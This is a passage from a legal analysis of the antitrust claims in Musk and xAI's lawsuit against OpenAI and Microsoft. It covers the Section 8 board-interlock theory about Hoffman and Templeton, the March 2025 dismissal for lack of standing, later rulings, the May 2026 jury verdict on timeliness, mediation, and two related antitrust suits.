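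Musk's lawyers argued that xAI's losses would be impossible to calculate in such a fast-moving market. They quoted Gonzalez Rogers's own 2020 ruling in *Epic Games v. Apple*, in which she granted part of an injunction. At the February hearing, she said Musk's case was "nothing like" that one (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped*).

The ruling did not end xAI's claim. The judge took no position on whether the condition existed, and she barely discussed the possibility that the investors had agreed among themselves. She found no "direct evidence" of a horizontal agreement, but the plaintiffs' case against the investors rested on inference. She also wrote that xAI had not alleged an actual agreement to collude between Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes its classic boycott claim vulnerable to a motion to dismiss as well as at trial.

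### Hoffman, Templeton and Section 8

OpenAI defends its rule on confidential information on the grounds that an investor with an active role in a competitor might misuse its secrets. By that reasoning, Microsoft might misuse them too, because it was OpenAI's largest investor, sold a competing chatbot and had an observer on OpenAI's board.

Section 8 bans one person from serving two competitors in order to remove an opportunity for the companies to share secrets or coordinate their plans. A plaintiff therefore doesn't need to prove that they did either. The ban applies only if the companies compete and are large enough, and if the person holds a position the law covers at each.

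To decide whether two companies were competitors, the Ninth Circuit in *TRW v. FTC* (1981) considered how far customers could use one company's products in place of the other's, whether the industry saw them as competing, and whether the companies made them in similar ways for similar customers. ChatGPT and Copilot probably meet this test for the period when Templeton was an observer, from November 2023 to July 2024.

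Hoffman is a harder case. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and sat on OpenAI's from March 2018 to March 2023. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT only in November 2022, and Microsoft released the chatbot that became Copilot in February 2023. The Microsoft annual report that named OpenAI as a competitor came out more than a year after he left OpenAI's board.

Section 8 also allows a one-year grace period when a change in circumstances makes a lawful overlap between boards unlawful. If OpenAI and Microsoft became competitors only when ChatGPT launched, Hoffman left well within that year. To avoid the grace period, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had competed earlier, perhaps in selling AI models to developers.

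**Does an observer count as a director?** Hoffman was a full voting director of both companies, but Templeton could not vote at OpenAI and was a vice president at Microsoft, not a board member. The plaintiffs therefore argued that Microsoft itself was the "person" serving on OpenAI's board, with Templeton as its agent. In *TRW*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 8 applies to corporations as well as individuals, which supports part of this argument.

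The plaintiffs admitted that no case seemed to address non-voting directors under Section 8. Courts had held in other areas of law that non-voting directors were not directors, because they had no formal power to act for the company. The plaintiffs argued, however, that Section 8 is about access to information, and that an observer hears everything a director hears. They also quoted Nadella, who said after Altman's removal that Microsoft would never again "get surprised like this". Microsoft obtained the observer seat eight days later.

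The judge seemed to agree with them at the hearing. Ortutay and O'Brien report that she had "significant concerns" about both Hoffman and Templeton. She said there would be no point in Templeton attending if Templeton did not pass on what she heard, "which is why she actually should not be there". However, the judge did not rule on the question.

The agencies argued that an observer "may be" a director, for example if a company uses one to get into meetings that Section 8 would otherwise bar it from attending. The law firm Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ* describes their position more broadly, as applying the same prohibitions to observers as to directors and officers.

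Under the 2024 thresholds, the ban on shared board members applied only if each company had more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits, and at least $4,855,900 in sales that competed with the other's products. The shared board members sat on the board of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which had almost no revenue of its own. The plaintiffs would therefore need the court to count the sales of its for-profit affiliates too, and they allege that all of these entities operate as a single enterprise.

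Microsoft's size may also put it outside Section 8, which does not apply if either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. Microsoft had revenue of about $212 billion in the year to June 2023, so it would have needed about $4.2 billion in sales of products that competed with OpenAI's. This seems unlikely, since Microsoft had only just begun to sell generative AI. The plaintiffs allege, on information and belief, that Microsoft passed the 2% mark, and they argue that the defendants have the burden of proving otherwise.

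Hoffman was also a general partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm with investments in several AI startups. Under a theory called "deputization", a firm counts as a director if someone sits on a board on its behalf. If Hoffman represented Greylock on OpenAI's board, and Greylock also had a representative on a competitor's board, Greylock itself could be in violation, even if no individual sat on both boards.

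The theory could therefore reach many more companies than Microsoft and OpenAI, but the plaintiffs would have to show that Hoffman acted for Greylock rather than for himself. They did not press this claim in the injunction motion because the law on partnerships was "complex and evolving". Deputization fits Templeton much better, since she was a Microsoft employee and held a seat Microsoft had obtained.

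### Whether resignation ends the claim

OpenAI argued that the Section 8 claim was moot because Hoffman and Templeton had both left its board. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission disagreed, saying that a resignation "is not sufficient, on its own" to end a Section 8 claim. They relied on *TRW*, in which the Ninth Circuit allowed the case to continue even though a director had resigned and sworn to avoid unlawful board seats in future. They also argued that the harm can continue after the overlap ends, because a company may keep a competitor's secrets for as long as they remain useful.

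The agencies filed their statement ten days before the change of presidential administration, but commissioners from both parties at the Federal Trade Commission supported it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, backed the filing with fellow Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak. He objected only to a section arguing that shared directors can also be an unfair method of competition, an argument that might have helped the plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) still treated the statement as a sign of closer scrutiny of company boards.

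Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless ruled for the defendants. She distinguished mootness, which concerns whether a dispute has ended since the plaintiff sued, from standing, which concerns whether there was a live dispute when the plaintiff sued. Suppose you sue your neighbour for playing the drums every night. If he stops the day after you sue, he has to convince the court that he won't start again, but if he had already stopped four months before, you would have to show that he is likely to.

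Hoffman had left OpenAI's board about 20 months before Musk and xAI filed the Section 8 claim, and Templeton had left four months before. In *United States v. W.T. Grant* (1953), the Supreme Court case the plaintiffs relied on, the director had resigned only after the government sued. *TRW* was closer to their situation, because the director in that case had resigned before the formal complaint. But the judge held that she could not follow *TRW* on this point without contradicting later Supreme Court decisions, especially *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998).

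The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the overlap was likely to return. They offered articles and interviews suggesting that Hoffman had been unhappy to leave OpenAI's board, but the judge found this evidence insufficient. She refused the injunction and dismissed Count XVI, the Section 8 claim. She did not decide whether the companies were competitors, whether an observer counts as a director or whether the size thresholds were met.

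Her reasoning has two gaps. First, she did not discuss the argument that Microsoft might still be benefiting from information it had obtained through the board seats, although a passage she quoted from *Steel Co.* leaves room for claims based on "continuing, present adverse effects". Second, the decisions she relied on concern orders about future conduct, but Count XVI also sought damages for past injury, which a plaintiff can ordinarily seek even if the conduct has stopped.

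Even so, xAI would have struggled to prove such damages. Musk started the company in March 2023, the month Hoffman left OpenAI's board, so Hoffman's five years on both boards could have hurt xAI only through information or plans that still mattered after he left. To prove damages from Templeton's eight months, xAI would have had to identify something Microsoft learned in OpenAI's boardroom and show that it had cost xAI money.

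## What happened to the antitrust claims after March 2025

The March 2025 order ended only one of the nine competition counts, the Section 8 claim about shared directors. It also removed Musk, but not xAI, from the claim about the investor condition. The rest of the antitrust case was still pending in July 2026. By then Gonzalez Rogers had held a full trial on other parts of the lawsuit without deciding whether the remaining antitrust claims were valid.

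### Dividing the case

The judge had offered an early trial of the "core claims", on the charitable trust and perhaps the contracts. These raised matters of public concern, which she considered more urgent than the private ones. They also looked more likely to succeed, since she called the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up", whereas xAI had failed to show that it was likely to win on the investor condition.

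On 4 April 2025 the judge scheduled that trial for March 2026, months later than she had offered, and stayed the antitrust claims indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). A stay usually halts the exchange of evidence on the claims it covers. If this one did, xAI could not obtain the evidence it most needed, OpenAI's agreements with its investors, during the stay.

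The two sides then proposed competing lists of claims for the first phase, and the judge adopted OpenAI's, which left out the competition claims. Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft* describes the plan as a two-phase trial beginning in 2026, though only the first phase had a date.

### What the May 2025 ruling reached

On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss, and press accounts of the result conflict. The headline of Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025) suggests that little was left. According to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025), the defendants could not escape "the bulk" of the suit. The rulings in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part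 Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) break down as follows:

| Result | Counts in the First Amended Complaint |
|---|---|
| Survived, at least in part | II (implied contract), IV (unjust enrichment), V (interference with contract, against Microsoft only), VI (constructive fraud), VII (fraud), XVIII (federal false advertising, for xAI only), XX (charitable trust), XXI (aiding a breach of duty, against Microsoft only) |
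| Dismissed, with permission to amend | III (implied covenant of good faith), XXV and XXVI (racketeering) |
| Dismissed, without permission to amend | I (express contract), VIII (aiding fraud), XIX (California false advertising), XXII to XXIV (derivative claims; XXIII had already fallen in March) |
| No ruling | IX to XVII (competition; XVI had already fallen in March) |

Of the 17 counts in the first three rows, nine failed and eight survived at least in part, so "most" is just about right numerically. "The bulk" fairly describes what mattered to Musk, since he kept his charity and fraud claims. Neither description shows what happened to the antitrust claims.

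The defendants also challenged the antitrust claims in their motions, but the judge closed the motions without ruling on those challenges. She barred the parties from repeating arguments "already made and resolved" in the order, but OpenAI and Microsoft would still be able to raise their antitrust objections again once the stay ended.

Some of the judge's reasoning on other claims could later hurt the antitrust case. She removed Musk from the federal false-advertising claim because "Musk is not xAI himself" and he had shown no injury of his own. In March, she had said much the same about the investor condition. The reasoning probably extends to most of the other competition counts, because the lost funding, costly computing power and hiring trouble they describe were all xAI's.

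When the judge dismissed the racketeering claims, she quoted OpenAI's objection that the plaintiffs had not explained how misuse of Musk's donations from 2018 could have harmed xAI, which launched in 2023. Where Counts IX to XI treat OpenAI's broken promises to Musk as anticompetitive conduct, they also don't explain how those broken promises could have harmed xAI.

She also held that OpenAI's for-profit affiliates could not be liable for interfering with OpenAI's own contract, because the complaint describes them as OpenAI under other names. A claim that the OpenAI companies conspired with one another would probably fail for a similar reason. To win under Section 1, xAI would need to prove an agreement that included an outsider, such as Microsoft or the investors.

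### From 26 counts to 21

Musk and xAI filed the Second Amended Complaint on 22 May 2025. It dropped Counts VIII and XIX and the three derivative claims, Counts XXII to XXIV. With the derivative claims gone, Zilis and Bonta left the case.

All nine competition counts remain in the revised complaint, renumbered VIII to XVI. The judge had allowed changes only to the good-faith and racketeering claims. The plaintiffs say their only other changes were to grammar, cross-references and mentions of dismissed claims and parties.

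However, the judge had already dismissed two of the 21 counts. Count I is the express-contract claim, and the plaintiffs acknowledge that she had dismissed it. They kept it because later counts rely on its text. Count XV is the Section 8 claim, which she had dismissed in March, and listing it again did not revive it. The only claim left against Hoffman and Templeton is the one under California's Unfair Competition Law.

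The plaintiffs also reserved the right to update their allegations "at the outset of Phase Two". They would need to do so because the complaint only covers events up to late 2024, before OpenAI's restructuring.

On 12 August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the three claims that the plaintiffs had rewritten. According to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025), she found that the racketeering counts still lacked detail on how the defendants had run OpenAI through a pattern of fraud, and that the good-faith claim duplicated the contract claim. This time she did not allow the plaintiffs to amend, according to The American Bazaar. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) confirms that two of the three were racketeering claims and that she allowed OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk to proceed.

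The August ruling did not change the status of the competition counts, but they became more important to xAI because, with the racketeering claims gone, its only other remaining claim was for federal false advertising.

### The trial on the other claims

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. In its motion, OpenAI (2025) challenged the counts of unjust enrichment, constructive fraud, fraud and breach of charitable trust. It did not need to challenge the competition counts while they were stayed.

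On 15 January 2026, the judge refused to end the case. Bloomberg Government reports that she left a jury to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors such as Musk, because she saw "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing". But she rejected the unjust-enrichment claim against Microsoft, because Musk had no contract-like relationship with the company and no evidence that it had kept any benefit unjustly.

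Her remark about Microsoft's knowledge does little to support the antitrust claims. If Microsoft knew that OpenAI had promised Musk it would stay a nonprofit, Microsoft might be liable for helping to break that promise, but this would not show that the two companies had agreed to deprive xAI of investors.

The trial was postponed to late April. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to have liability tried before remedies. Both stages belonged to the first phase of the lawsuit, so neither would have covered the antitrust claims.

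Musk dropped his fraud claims just before jury selection. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted up to $134 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, and that two of the original 26 claims would go to trial. Those two were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune presumably counted the claim against Microsoft as part of the charitable trust claim, since Microsoft could be liable only if OpenAI had breached its duties. It did not count the stayed competition claims, which Musk had not dropped. xAI had no claim of its own in the trial.

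On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision was the judge's, and she accepted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk also lost his case against Microsoft. The time limit for suing was three years, Fortune (2026) reports, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

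Whether Musk had sued in time had been in dispute for at least a year. When OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the fraud claim, it argued that the time limit had started to run in 2019, when Altman emailed Musk about the first for-profit company. In May 2025 she declined to dismiss the claim on that basis, because the email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that the alleged promises were about. That July she struck out 16 of OpenAI's 55 defences, including an argument that Musk had filed too late, according to Law360. Some version of the argument evidently still reached the jury.

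The verdict rested on timeliness, which should not defeat the antitrust claims. Federal antitrust law gives a private plaintiff four years to sue for damages, normally counted from the injury. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and it joined the lawsuit in November 2024, so any injury to xAI was then less than two years old.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge". The antitrust claims may delay his appeal of the verdict, because a losing party in federal court can normally appeal only after the judge has disposed of every claim in the case. Gonzalez Rogers can allow an earlier appeal by entering a separate judgment on the claims she has already decided.

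### Mediation and the July 2026 order

Within days of the verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing for both an appeal and a possible second phase on antitrust, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026).

Gonzalez Rogers first sought a settlement, and by 1 July 2026 she had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the purpose as the "just, speedy, and inexpensive resolution" of the antitrust and other claims, probably including xAI's false-advertising claim. The appointment did not resolve any legal question about the claims, because a mediator helps the parties negotiate but cannot rule on the claims or force a settlement.

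On 10 July Swift and Wilts reported that Musk had won an order that "could lead to" consideration of his antitrust claims. They may have meant the mediation order or a later one. Either way, they reported only that the claims might be heard, without suggesting that the judge had found them sound.

If the talks fail and the second phase goes ahead, the defendants' obvious first step would be another motion to dismiss, because the judge has never ruled on the objections they raised to the antitrust claims in early 2025. The two sides would still have to exchange evidence on any surviving claims, so her estimate of 2027 or 2028 for a trial of the whole case still looks realistic.

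### Two other antitrust suits

Two other lawsuits cover some of the same ground, but neither decides xAI's claims in California. In its Texas suit, xAI objects to Apple's building ChatGPT into its devices, which concerns how OpenAI reaches customers and has little to do with Microsoft or investors. xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, settled with Apple on confidential terms. In September 2026 the Texas court refused to let OpenAI see the terms, finding them irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, which continues (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The second suit is closer to the California case because ChatGPT users accuse Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing, an arrangement that Musk and xAI also challenge. A federal judge in California dismissed the users' antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send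 the dispute to arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The dismissal does not bind xAI, which was not a party, and the users complain as customers while xAI complains as a competitor. The ruling could help Microsoft against xAI if the judge found that the exclusive arrangement did not harm competition, but would help much less if the claim failed over the users' own injury.
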